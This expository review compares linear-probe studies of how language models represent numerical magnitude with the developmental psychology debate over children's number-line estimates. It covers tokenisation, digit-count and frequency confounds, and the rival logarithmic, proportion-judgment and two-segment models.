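# Telling magnitude representations from surface-feature artifacts in language model probes

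## What does it mean to find a magnitude inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, which interpretability researchers examine to find out what the network has learned about the things the text describes. Some of them look for magnitudes, such as the size of a number, the length of a time span, or the position of a city on a map. Several groups report that a linear probe, a very simple statistical tool, can recover such magnitudes from a model's internal states, and they describe the result as an internal number line or a map of space and time. This does not settle whether the probe recovers the quantity itself or some feature of how people write it. Developmental psychologists have argued over a similar question since 2003. They ask children to mark where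 a number belongs on a line, and they disagree about how much of the pattern in the marks comes from the child's idea of number and how much from the task and the notation.

### From a written number to a hidden state

A program called a tokeniser prepares text for a language model by cutting the text into units called tokens and replacing each token with an identifier from a fixed list. The identifiers of numerals are unrelated to their values. Cacioli (2026) reports in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* that in Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, the token for 9 has the identifier 24 and the token for 10 has the identifier 605. The model uses the identifier to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that nothing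 in this procedure ties the embedding to the numeral's value. If a model treats 153 and 154 as neighbours, it learned to do so from the texts in which the two tokens occurred.

Tokenisers also differ in how they split numbers. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B uses one token per digit (Levy and Geva, 2024, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*). Mistral 7B therefore splits 4521 into four digit tokens. Llama 3 splits it into two, 452 and 1, because tokenisers of this type group digits in threes from the left and put any remainder in a last token (*Number Cookbook*, 2024). The token 452 can therefore represent 452 in one text and 4,520 in another, depending on the digits that follow it. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between commercial models in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. OpenAI's GPT-4o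 splits the digits of 922,436.38 into 922, 436 and 38, whereas Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro splits them one by one. For Claude, they could report only a token count, because Anthropic does not publish its tokeniser.

A number's digit count can differ from its token count. Going from 9 to 10 adds a digit, and it also adds a token in Mistral 7B but not in Llama 3.

One can also write the same quantity as 4521, as 4.521 × 10³ or as "four thousand five hundred twenty-one". The first string shows that the number is in the thousands by its four digits, the second by its exponent, and the third by the word "thousand". A magnitude representation here means an internal state that varies with the size of the quantity and is much the same for all three strings. Models are not guaranteed to have such a state, and their answers can change with the notation. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan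 (2026) gave five open systems word problems whose quantities appeared in several equivalent forms, such as 8230 and 8.23 × 10³, or 2 m and 200 cm. The systems solved 97 to almost 100 percent of the problems in their standard form, but solved every version of only 85 to 98 percent of them.

After the lookup, the embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, it is

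new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part of each layer brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's state separately. The running total for one token at one layer is the hidden state. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so even a short sentence produces several hundred hidden states for a researcher to choose from, each made up of 4,096 numbers.

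The choice of token matters for long numbers. These models process text from left to right, so in Llama 3 the hidden state at 452 cannot reflect the 1 that comes next. Researchers therefore usually take the hidden state at the number's last token. Levy and Geva also leave the first few layers out of their averages, because the model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a multi-token number.

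### Probes and what they measure

A probe is a small model that someone trains to predict a property of the input from hidden states. A linear probe for magnitude has the form

ŷ = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and ŷ is the predicted magnitude. The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w picks out one direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given state lies. This is where the talk of number lines comes from.

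*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025) is a typical example. They gave Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, using a thousand questions for each length. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of the number, because the raw values span too wide a range for a stable fit. They used ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights.

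The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean).

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the mean. A probe can have a high R² on a logarithmic scale and still predict individual numbers rather poorly. Zhu and colleagues obtained high R² values at all layers, yet fewer than half of the predictions fell within one percent of the true number.

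R² also means little if it is computed on the same data used to fit the probe. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a probe to hidden states for 26 numbers. The probe had 4,096 weights for only 26 targets, so the fit was perfect at every layer and could not show which layers carried more information. Held-out testing avoids this problem by fitting the probe on some examples and scoring it on others. Zhu and colleagues held out a tenth of their questions. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) also excluded every number in the test set from the training set.

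Two other methods look at the arrangement of the hidden states without fitting weights to a target. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the states spread out most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining spread, and so on. The researcher supplies no labels, so if numbers line up by size along the first component, size is related to the largest differences between the hidden states, though it need not cause them. Before relying on a magnitude direction, Cacioli required the first component for numbers from 1 to 1000 to correlate above 0.80 with the logarithm of the number. In the companion study of the numbers 4 to 20, Cacioli found that the first component correlated at 0.83 on average with whether a number has one digit or two.

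In representational similarity analysis, the researcher measures the distance between the hidden states for each pair of numbers, which gives 325 distances for 26 numbers. A theory of what the model represents predicts which pairs should be close and which far apart. The researcher computes a rank correlation between the measured distances and those each theory predicts, then compares the theories' scores. The method can rank only the theories that the researcher tests.

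### Decodable, organised, used

The statement that a model "represents" magnitude can mean three things. The weakest is that the value is decodable, meaning a probe can predict it from the hidden state. A stronger claim is that the hidden states are organised by value, so that numbers of similar size lie close together and the main differences among the states follow size. The third is that the model uses this organisation when it produces an answer. A probe can succeed even if the states are not organised by value, and the model may not use that organisation even where it exists.

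Decodability is the easiest of these to establish, and it depends on the probe as well as on the model. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested whether the hidden state at the end of a prompt retains the last digit of a number in the question. A standard probe failed, with accuracies between 0.12 and 0.27. A second probe, which used sets of ten questions that differed only in that digit, read it with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models.

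Conversely, a successful probe may be detecting something correlated with the labelled property instead of the property itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may score well because the hidden state identifies the word and most words belong to a particular category. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes for generating hypotheses but reject them as evidence that a model relies on the property.

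Experiments with numbers show that a model may not use a value that can be decoded from its hidden states. Zhu and colleagues could read an input number from the hidden states of all the tokens after it. When they replaced those states with states from a question about a different number, the model's sum hardly changed, except at the final token. They concluded that the model "memorized" the value at most of these positions without using it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. A linear probe on the hidden state gave the right answer in 94 to 99 percent of cases, while the models' own answers were right in 50 to 70 percent.

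A model that organises magnitudes by size internally does not necessarily use that organisation. Cacioli's study of Weber's law found that two models arrange durations and distances by size, yet performed at chance when asked which of two durations or distances was greater.

### Why length looks like size

Someone who cannot read Thai numerals could still sort Thai price tags fairly well by putting the longest numbers last, because a whole number with more digits is always larger than one with fewer. Similarly, a probe that detects only the length of a number will produce predictions that rise with the number's value, and a chart of those predictions will look much like a number line.

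Held-out testing can't rule out that a probe is relying on length, because long numbers are large in the test set too. Zhu and colleagues used numbers from 10 to nearly ten billion, and over such a range the digit count alone places each number within a factor of ten. In their plot for the first layer of Llama 2, the predictions fall into horizontal bands, one for each length, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that early layers respond to how many digit tokens a number has. In middle layers the bands disappear and the predictions follow the individual numbers closely, so the probe cannot be relying on length alone there. But R² was high at both depths, so the score alone would not have distinguished the two patterns.

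A number's length tracks its size in ordinary digits, but not in scientific notation or in words. 4.521 × 10³ is as long as 4.521 × 10⁹, and "nine thousand" is shorter than "seven hundred seventy-seven". Probes predict less accurately when the notation changes. One that Yuchi and colleagues fitted to ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted to scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals, although a probe fitted to both exceeded 0.998. Each single-notation probe had apparently relied in part on something specific to its notation, which may or may not have been length.

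An experimenter can also write the numbers in ordinary digits and hold their length fixed. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model had to judge whether the sum of two numbers exceeds a third. On items where the sum and the third number have the same digit count, accuracy still fell from 0.93 to 0.62 as those two values got closer, so length cannot explain the drop.

A number's frequency in text, like its length, varies with its size. Among six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1000 in web pages, Cacioli found that frequency falls steadily as numbers grow. A hidden state that reflected only how familiar a numeral is would also vary with size.

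This leaves several candidates for what a probe or a distance analysis has found. The table shows how far apart each candidate would place three pairs of numbers. Ranks are positions in the set 12, 99, 100, 120, 900. The digit comparison aligns the numbers on the right and fills empty places with zeros.

| Candidate content | 99 and 100 | 100 and 900 | 12 and 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (difference) | 1 | 800 | 108 |
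| Log value (difference in base-10 logarithms) | 0.004 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rank in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Digit count (difference) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate digits (places that differ) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Similarity of strings (edits that turn one into the other) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Measured by value or log value, 99 and 100 are close together, while 100 and 900 are far apart. Under digit count and the last two rows, 100 is closer to 900 than to 99. Much of the published disagreement is about which row fits best. Levy and Geva argue for separate digits, partly because models that get a sum wrong tend to miss by one digit, answering 633 or 823 instead of 833, and seldom by a small amount, as in 831. However, a hidden state with thousands of entries can hold more than one of these representations, and Levy and Geva accept that a digit code may exist alongside others for the same number.

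## What did children's number-line estimates seem to show, and what else could explain them?

In the number-line task, an experimenter gives a child a line labeled only at its ends, usually with 0 on the left and 100 or 1000 on the right, and asks the child to mark where another number belongs. The child gets a fresh line for each number. A mark halfway along a 0–100 line counts as an estimate of 50. Perfect estimates, plotted against the numbers given, would fall on the straight line y = x. Young children's plots are curved because the children put small numbers too far to the right and crowd the large ones together near the end. Link, Huber and colleagues (2014), in *Unbounding the mental number line*, mention children who place 9 at about 40 on a line that ends at 100.

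### From a curve to a straight line

People are slower and less accurate at comparing two numbers when the numbers are close together or both large. Older experiments had left open which of two models explains this, and psychologists hoped the number-line task would settle it. In the logarithmic-ruler model, people hold numbers on a log-compressed mental scale and are equally unsure of every position on it. In the accumulator model, the scale is evenly spaced, but the uncertainty grows in proportion to the number, a pattern called scalar variability. Under both models, 8 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 2 and 3. Dotan and Dehaene (2016), in *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping*, note that the two models describe people's behaviour equally well.

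A number-line task could distinguish a compressed mental scale from an evenly spaced one if children put each mark where the number sits on their mental scale. A compressed scale should then produce a curve, and an evenly spaced scale a straight line with more scatter among the larger numbers. Kanayet and Opfer (2009) write in *Why Children's Number-line Estimates Follow Fechner's Law* that the test is straightforward if one assumes "a one-to-one mapping between position estimates and internal representations". Most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

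Siegler and Opfer (2003), in *The Development of Numerical Estimation*, gave the task to second-, fourth- and sixth-graders, who are roughly 8, 10 and 12 years old, and to adults. Everyone worked with both a 0–100 and a 0–1000 line. The analysis compares two regression equations,

y = a + b·x  and  y = a + b·ln x,

where x is the number given, y is the estimate, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. The equation that leaves the smaller errors, and so has the higher R², counts as the better description of a child or of a group's median estimates. The two equations make very different predictions in places. A log curve that runs from 1 to 1000 and fills the whole line is y = 144.76 · ln x, and it puts 150 at about 725.

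On the 0–1000 line, a log curve fit the estimates of nearly all second-graders and about half the fourth-graders better than a straight line did, while the straight line fit better for almost all sixth-graders and adults. Second-graders whose estimates were logarithmic on this line gave more linear estimates on the 0–100 line. Siegler and Opfer concluded that neither of the older models was right. In their view, a child has several representations of number at once, some logarithmic and some linear. With age and experience, the child relies more often on the linear one, first for small ranges and later for large ones, a change known as the log-to-linear shift.

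Among Kanayet and Opfer's second-graders, a log curve fit estimates on the 0–1000 line better than a straight line did (R² of 0.91 versus 0.83). On the 0–100 line, the straight line fit better (0.98 versus 0.80). The study was meant to compare explanations of the curved pattern, so it left out five children whose estimates already looked like those of adults. The 0.91 therefore comes from children selected partly for having non-linear estimates, and even among them a straight line accounts for most of the variation.

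Other findings also supported this account. Kindergarteners produce log curves on the 0–100 line, and second-graders produce straight lines. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2008) gave a number-line task to the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little formal schooling. The adults' estimates were logarithmic, but members who had attended Portuguese-language schools gave linear estimates, which suggests that experience rather than maturation drives the change. Opfer and Siegler (2007) told children the correct position of a single number. The correction worked especially well when the number was near 150 on the 0–1000 line, where the log curve and the straight line are furthest apart. After one correction, some children's estimates became nearly linear along the entire line. A child learning positions one at a time would improve only near 150, so the researchers took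 the sudden, general improvement as a sign that the child had switched representations.

Even so, children could produce a curved plot without a compressed mental scale. Jessica Cantlon and colleagues (2009) defended the accumulator model by proposing that children mark how similar a number feels to each end of the line rather than how far it is from each end. If uncertainty grows with size, 150 and 1000 are harder to tell apart than 1 and 150, so a child with an evenly spaced scale would put 150 closer to 1000. Kanayet and Opfer object that this reasoning predicts a curve on every line, including the 0–100 line, where second-graders' estimates are nearly straight. Their objection counts against this proposal but leaves open whether something else about the task bends the estimates.

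### Judging a part against a whole

Hilary Barth and Annie Paladino (2011) responded to Siegler and Opfer with a paper subtitled "evidence against a representational shift". They argued that placing a number on a line with two labelled ends requires judging a proportion. To place 43 on a line that ends at 100, a child needs some idea of how large 43 and 100 are, and a way of relating the two. Errors can come from the child's sense of either number or from how the child relates them. Slusser, Santiago and Barth (2013), in *Developmental change in numerical estimation*, set out this proportion-judgment account in full and tested it on children aged 5 to 10.

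The mathematics comes from research on perception. According to Stevens' power law, something of actual size x has a perceived size of α·x^β, where α sets the scale and β measures the bias. If β is below 1, perceived size grows more slowly than actual size. Ian Spence (1990) applied the law to proportions. Suppose the line ends at R. The number x divides the range into a part of size x and a remainder of size R − x. If the child perceives both according to the power law and marks the share that the first seems to take up, α cancels out and the estimate is

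y = R · x^β / (x^β + (R − x)^β).

The only constant left to fit is β, while the log and linear equations each have two. When β is 1, the formula reduces to y = x, so the estimates are perfect.

With R = 100 and β = 0.5, the powers are square roots. For the number 10, they are √10 = 3.16 and √90 = 9.49. The first is a quarter of their sum, so the child marks 25. For 50, the two roots are equal, so the child marks 50. For 90, the two roots from the first example swap, so the child marks 75. The child therefore overestimates numbers in the lower half and underestimates those in the upper half.

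A log curve through the first two of these estimates, 25 for 10 and 50 for 50, rises by 25 units as x grows fivefold, so its slope is 25 / ln 5 = 15.5. At 90 it reaches 50 + 15.5 · ln 1.8, or about 59. The table compares this curve with the proportion formula, which researchers call the one-cycle model, and with a two-cycle model in which the child also uses the midpoint.

| Number given | Log curve | One-cycle, β = 0.5 | Two-cycle, β = 0.5 |
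|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 17 |
| 25 | 39 | 37 | 25 |
| 40 | 47 | 45 | 33 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 53 | 55 | 67 |
| 75 | 56 | 63 | 75 |
| 90 | 59 | 75 | 83 |

The log curve and the one-cycle curve are never more than 3 units apart between 10 and 50, but they are 16 apart at 90. A researcher who asks mostly about small numbers will therefore have trouble telling the two curves apart. Slusser and colleagues criticize most earlier studies for relying on small numbers in this way. Those studies sampled the lower end heavily because the log curve and the straight line differ most there, so they collected little data where the proportion formula differs from the log curve.

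The two-cycle model, which goes back to Hollands and Dyre (2000), describes a child who knows where 50 belongs and judges each number within its own half of the line. The formula applies with R = 50 to numbers below 50, and in the same way to the distance past 50 for numbers above it. In the table, this reduces the error at 10 from 15 units to 7 with the same β. The two-cycle estimates alternate above and below y = x but stay close enough to it that a straight line fits them well. On this account, a child's plot can change from curved to nearly straight because the child uses one more reference point, even if the child perceives the numbers' magnitudes no more accurately than before.

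Two changes can then drive development, together or separately. β may approach 1 as children become more familiar with numbers, and children may use more reference points. The youngest may not use the right end of the line if 100 or 1000 means little to them. They would then be making an open-ended judgment of size, so their estimates should follow the plain power law. An abrupt change is possible on this account too, since a child can start using the midpoint from one trial to the next.

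Slusser and colleagues had children of 7 and 8 mark numbers spread evenly over 0–100 and 0–1000 lines. On the 0–1000 line, the two-cycle model had an R² of 0.994 for the group's median estimates, compared with 0.980 for the straight line and 0.560 for the log curve. On the 0–100 line, the values were 0.990, 0.986 and 0.856. The log curve clearly fails for these children, but the two-cycle model fits only slightly better than the straight line. As the account predicts, β was higher for the older children and on the smaller line. It was 0.35 for the 7-year-olds and 0.56 for the 8-year-olds on the larger line, and 0.59 and 0.72 on the smaller one. Siegler and Opfer had attributed the difference between the two lines to children switching representations. In the two-cycle account, a child uses the same procedure on both lines but is more biased about unfamiliar numbers.

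The evidence is thinner for the youngest children, whose curved plots gave rise to the idea of a logarithmic stage. In the 5- and 6-year-old group, Slusser and colleagues excluded 13 of 33 children, mostly because their marks bore no relation to the numbers, and only five of the remaining 20 were aged 5. For those five, the plain power law (R² = 0.866) and the log curve (R² = 0.864) fit almost equally well on the 0–100 line, and both describe a compressed pattern. The proportion-judgment account still assumes that children have some internal sense of how large a number is, since its formula includes the perceived sizes of the part and the remainder. But on this account, one can't read the spacing of that internal scale directly from the shape of the plot, because the ends of the line and the child's reference points also affect the shape.

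Slusser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the scatter of the estimates. Siegler and Opfer had rejected the accumulator model partly because the scatter did not grow with the size of the number. But nobody can place a number beyond the end of the line, so the task limits how much estimates of large numbers can vary.

### Two straight segments and the bend between them

Other researchers doubted that the children's plots were smooth curves. A steep straight segment followed by a shallow one looks much like a log curve, especially when the data are noisy. Two groups proposed the two-segment shape but explained it differently.

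Korbinian Moeller and colleagues (2009) attributed this pattern to the way people write numbers. In place-value notation, the 6 in 60 stands for ten times as much as the 6 alone, so the distance from 10 to 60 is ten times the distance from 1 to 6. A first-grader may understand that two-digit numbers are larger than one-digit numbers but not that they are larger by a factor of ten. Such a child spreads the one-digit numbers over too much of the line and squeezes the two-digit numbers into the rest. If the child places 10 at 40 and 100 at the end, each step among the one-digit numbers takes up 4 units of the line, and each step among the two-digit numbers takes up only two-thirds of a unit. As children learn to combine tens and units, the two segments merge into a single straight line. This two-linear account is the closest in this literature to the suspicion that a probe detects digit count,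 because it explains part of a "number line" by the point where numbers gain a digit.

Ebersbach, Luwel and colleagues (2008), in *The relationship between the shape of the mental number line and familiarity*, attributed the bend to which numbers each child knows. They tested 78 children aged 5 to 9 and measured how far each could count. Two straight segments fit the estimates better than a log curve or a single straight line did, and the position of the bend correlated with the range of numbers the child was familiar with. On this view, children space familiar numbers evenly. Sella, Lucangeli and Zorzi (2020), in *The interplay between spatial ordinal knowledge, linearity of number-space mapping, and arithmetic*, describe children placing unfamiliar numbers towards the right-hand end of the line, in no reliable order.

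The place-value and familiarity explanations therefore predict bends in different places. If place value causes the bend, it should lie at 10 for every child who has not yet mastered two-digit numbers. If familiarity causes it, it should lie at 12 for a child who can count to 12 and at 40 for one who can count to 40, and it should move right as the child learns. A log curve flattens steadily, with no bend, and is half as steep at 20 as at 10. The one-cycle curve is flattest at the middle of the line, where its slope equals β, and then steepens again. This turning point depends on the line's range, not the notation, so it falls at 50 on a 0–100 line and at 500 on a 0–1000 line.

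Dackermann, Huber and colleagues (2015), in *An integration of competing accounts on children's number line estimation*, compared all these shapes using data that Moeller's group had collected from 128 Austrian first-graders with an average age of 7 years and 4 months. The children had placed 18 numbers on a 0–100 line. Dackermann and colleagues fitted each model to each child's estimates separately and averaged the results. In the table below, adjusted R² is R² lowered to account for the number of constants a model has to fit. AICc, the corrected Akaike information criterion, also combines misfit with a penalty for extra constants, and the table shows how far each model's AICc is from the best one. The last column gives the average squared error on held-out estimates.

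| Model | Constants fitted | Adjusted R² | AICc above best | Held-out squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two segments, bend fixed at 10 | 3 | 0.77 | 0 | 172 |
| Two segments, bend free | 4 | 0.77 | 4.3 | 173 |
| Log curve | 2 | 0.69 | 7.4 | 205 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.59 | 11.0 | 262 |
| One-cycle | 1 | 0.49 | 12.2 | 281 |
| Two-cycle | 1 | 0.04 | 23.0 | 554 |

By a common rule of thumb, a model that scores more than 10 points above the best on this criterion has essentially no support. That rules out the straight line and both proportion models, while the log curve still has weak support. When the position of the bend was free to vary, it was estimated at 11.78, close to 10. Dackermann and colleagues think it implausible that children finishing first grade know the numbers only up to 12, so they attribute the bend to place value.

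However, the fitting procedure will find a bend even in a curve that has none, so a fitted bend is weaker evidence than it looks. When Kanayet and Opfer fitted two segments to a smooth log curve for the 0–1000 line, the best bend was at 30.87, a number where nothing changes in the notation. The location of the bend fitted to a smooth curve depends on the range of the line and on which numbers the researcher includes, and half of the 18 numbers in the Austrian study were below 20. A bend near 10 therefore supports the place-value account only to the extent that two segments fit better than a smooth curve. They do in the Austrian data, where the held-out error is 172 for the two segments and 205 for the smooth curve.

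Kanayet and Opfer also argued that the two-segment model overfits, meaning that it has enough adjustable constants to fit noise in the data. They took the slopes and bend from the 0–1000 line and used them to predict estimates on other lines. On the 0–100 line the predictions were off by 383 units on average, compared with 5 for the log-to-linear account. The error was this large because the predictions ran far past the end of the line. The first segment rises by almost 21 units for every unit of x, a slope suited to a line ten times as long. The log-to-linear account, by contrast, used a new equation for each line, which for the 0–100 line was y = x. Kanayet and Opfer reply that familiarity depends on the number and not on the line, so the constants should carry over. It is fair to expect that of the bend, but much less fair to expect it of the slopes, which have to change with the length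 of the scale.

### The 2011 exchange over overfitting

The main reply to the proportion-judgment account was also a charge of overfitting. In *The powers of noise-fitting* (2011), John Opfer, Robert Siegler and Christopher Young argued that fitting cyclic curves to number-line data capitalises on chance. Although each cyclic model has only one constant, the concern is that a wavy curve can match random ups and downs in one set of estimates and then predict new ones badly. Opfer, Siegler and Young therefore used leave-one-out cross-validation, a form of held-out testing that holds out each data point in turn. The log-to-linear account predicted better on a compilation of earlier data sets. Barth, Slusser and colleagues summarise and answer these arguments in *A sense of proportion* (2011).

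Barth and colleagues raised several objections to this test. The earlier studies had few numbers near the right end of the line, where the proportion models make their distinctive predictions. Opfer, Siegler and Young also measured errors as percentages of the correct value, so a miss of one unit counts as 33 percent at 3 but about 1 percent at 90. This gives far more weight to small numbers, on which the log curve does well. They also sorted the children into "logarithmic" and "linear" groups before running the test, so the full data had already influenced which model each child received, which cross-validation is meant to prevent.

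Barth and colleagues then cross-validated the models on Barth and Paladino's data, using squared errors and no prior sorting. For the 7-year-olds, the two-cycle model had the lowest error, 13.6, against 15.5 for the straight line and 236.5 for the log curve. For the 5-year-olds, the plain power law had the lowest error, 26.4, against 27.9 for a modified one-cycle model, 34.4 for the log curve, 51.3 for the straight line and 66.3 for the standard one-cycle model. For the older children, this is fairly good evidence that the two-cycle model wasn't just fitting noise, since a curve that followed chance fluctuations should predict held-out points badly. The evidence is weaker for the younger children. Their best model is again a smoothly compressed curve without the S-shape that marks a proportion judgment, and the proportion-judgment account fits only if we also assume that these children ignored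 the right end of the line.

The two sides also disagreed about feedback. Opfer, Siegler and Young found that β jumped abruptly after a child was corrected on one number, and took this as support for a shift between representations. Barth and colleagues replied that the correction probably gives the child a new reference point, which would improve estimates across the whole line at once, and that their opponents had not tested this possibility. *How feedback improves children's numerical estimation* later tested it with 117 second-graders, and the effects of feedback matched the quantitative predictions for added reference points.

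Ebersbach, Luwel and Verschaffel (2013), in *Comparing apples and pears in studies on magnitude estimations*, point out that the proportion-judgment studies also have a weakness, because the experimenters showed children where the middle number belongs before testing them. In the procedure that Slusser and colleagues describe, a child first guessed where the halfway number goes, then saw the correct position and was told that the number belongs in the middle because it is half of the one at the end. Children who have just learned where 50 goes are likely to be accurate around 50, which is also what the two-cycle model predicts. The children may therefore have used the midpoint as a reference point because the experimenters had just taught it to them.

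This could help to explain why children of about the same age produced such different results. The two-cycle model was the best-fitting model for Barth and Paladino's 7-year-olds and the worst-fitting for the Austrian first-graders, who also practised on 50 but got no feedback. Likewise, the log curve had an R² of 0.91 on the 0–1000 line for Kanayet and Opfer's second-graders and 0.56 for Slusser and colleagues' 7- and 8-year-olds. Kanayet and Opfer chose their numbers so that knowing the halfway point would matter as little as possible, but they also excluded the most accurate children, so the midpoint lesson isn't the only possible explanation.

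Dackermann and colleagues suggest that the accounts may apply at different ages, with familiarity and place value shaping early estimates and reference points shaping later ones. In the more recent *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation*, a mixture of the original account's two curves, a log curve and a straight line, described 89 percent of participants better than the competing models did. Such a mixture can take any shape between the two, so we can infer little from its good fit about what produces the compression. Comparing fits on the standard task could do little more to settle the argument, so psychologists changed the task itself, for instance by removing the right-hand end of the line.

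## How did psychologists test the rival explanations, and what carries over to language models?

A child placing a number on a line from 0 to 100 can judge it against both ends. The proportion-judgment account holds that the right-hand end shapes the estimates. If so, people should respond differently on a line without a fixed right-hand end. Dale Cohen and Daryn Blanc-Goldhammer (2011) tested this with a short line labelled 0 and 1 at its ends to show the length of one unit. Participants stretched the line with the mouse until it matched a given number. Researchers call this the unbounded task and the standard version the bounded task.

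### Removing the right-hand end

On the bounded line, the adults in that study were most consistent near the ends and the middle and less consistent in between, so the scatter of their estimates forms an M when plotted against the number. People who use the ends and the midpoint as reference points should produce this pattern, because they have little to estimate when a number is close to a reference point. On the unbounded line, the scatter grew with the number. Cohen and Blanc-Goldhammer took this as support for the accumulator model, which Siegler and Opfer had rejected.

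Link and colleagues gave both tasks to 233 children in grades one to four and to 68 university students. The bounded line ran 0–10 for first grade, 0–20 for second, 0–100 for third, 0–1000 for fourth and 0–10,000 for the adults. The unbounded line used numbers below 20 for everyone. The researchers excluded 61 people with missing or unsystematic answers, then found which of six models best fit each remaining person's answers. They counted a straight line or a plain power law as direct estimation, and a one-cycle or two-cycle curve as proportion judgment. The table gives the percentage of each group in these two categories; a few people fell into neither.

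| Group | Bounded: direct | Bounded: proportion | Unbounded: direct | Unbounded: proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grade | 85 | 15 | 85 | 9 |
| Second grade | 74 | 21 | 91 | 9 |
| Third grade | 31 | 69 | 93 | 0 |
| Fourth grade | 35 | 65 | 91 | 5 |
| Adults | 70 | 30 | 85 | 4 |

Proportion judgment became common in third grade, but only on the bounded line. The scatter in the estimates there rose steadily with the number in the first two grades and took the M shape from third grade on. On the unbounded line, the scatter rose with the number in every group.

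The adults probably did use reference points on the bounded line, because the scatter of their estimates was M-shaped. They look like an exception because direct estimation best described 70 percent of them, but their estimates were so accurate that all six models had an average adjusted R² between 0.981 and 0.985. The choice of a best model is therefore nearly arbitrary, and the scatter distinguished direct estimation from the use of reference points when the shape of the curve could not.

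Link and colleagues' study has two weaknesses. Third-graders were the first group to use a line as long as 0–100, so the change between second and third grade could come from the longer range as well as from age. The study also left the log curve out of its comparison. The results are therefore useful evidence about children's use of reference points, but much weaker evidence about whether young children have a logarithmic scale.

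Cohen and Barbara Sarnecka (2014) addressed development more directly by giving children both the bounded and unbounded number-line tasks and estimating each child's bias. The bias changed with age on the bounded line but was unrelated to age on the unbounded one. If children's representation of number shifted from logarithmic to linear, the bias should change with age on both lines. Cohen and Sarnecka concluded that children instead get better at the subtraction or division that the bounded line requires.

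### One bias in four tasks

Cohen, Blanc-Goldhammer and Quinlan (2018), in *A mathematical model of how people solve most variants of the number-line*, turned this reasoning into a model. A person converts a numeral into a sense of quantity and then converts the quantity into a length. Either step can be biased, and a power law with exponent β describes the combined bias. The strategy then depends on the task. On a bounded line, people weigh the part against the remainder, so the cyclic formulas of the proportion-judgment account apply. On an unbounded line, they measure outward from zero, and the length in units is

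y = x^β.

Participants may also estimate in stages. Someone who is asked for 12 might first estimate 10 and then add 2, which gives 10^β + 2^β. If the formulas describe the strategies correctly, β should be the same in every version of the task.

In the first experiment, 163 students each completed 360 trials of one version. The numbers ranged from 2 to 21, and the bounded line ended at 22. The average β was 1.10 on the bounded line and 1.15 on the unbounded one, and a Bayesian test gave almost no evidence either way on whether the two differ. In the second experiment, 161 other students saw a mark on the line and typed the number it stood for. This reverses the task, so the researchers inverted the exponent before comparing. The unbounded line gave 1.14, close to its value in the first experiment, but the bounded line gave 1.27. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the cyclic formula misestimates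 β, since it had done so on simulated data with a known β.

All four averages are above 1, so these adults slightly stretched the larger numbers. The log-to-linear account predicts a β of 1 for adults, or below 1 for anyone who has not completed the shift. But β combines bias about numbers with bias about lengths, and no model in this literature separates them. The result counts against a linear representation of number only if adults judge length without bias, which Cohen and colleagues assume for the sake of argument but do not defend.

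### One constant in eight tasks

John Opfer's group answered with a model of its own and a larger set of tasks. The mixed log-linear model blends the two curves of the original account. Kim and Opfer, in *Development of Numerosity Estimation*, write it as

y = a · [(1 − λ) · x + λ · (R / ln R) · ln x],

where R is the number at the right end, a is a scaling constant and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the logarithmic part. The factor R / ln R makes the log curve reach R when x is R. On a 0–30 line with a = 1, the model places 15 at 15 if λ is 0, at 19.4 if λ is 0.5 and at 23.9 if λ is 1.

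Qin, Kim and Opfer (2017), in *Varieties of Numerical Estimation*, the conference version of the study mentioned above, fitted this model to 118 children from kindergarten to second grade and 40 adults. Each person did eight tasks, one for each combination of numerals or dots, a line with or without a right-hand end, and the presence or absence of information about where 15 belongs. λ fell with age and was higher for dots than for numerals. It was also higher when the line had no right-hand end, which goes against Cohen and Sarnecka's view that this unbounded task is the easier one. People with a high λ on one task tended to have a high λ on the others, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. λ predicted arithmetic scores after the researchers controlled for age, whereas the constants of the competing models seldom did. The journal version, *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation* (2024), concludes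 that representations of magnitude play the largest part in the task.

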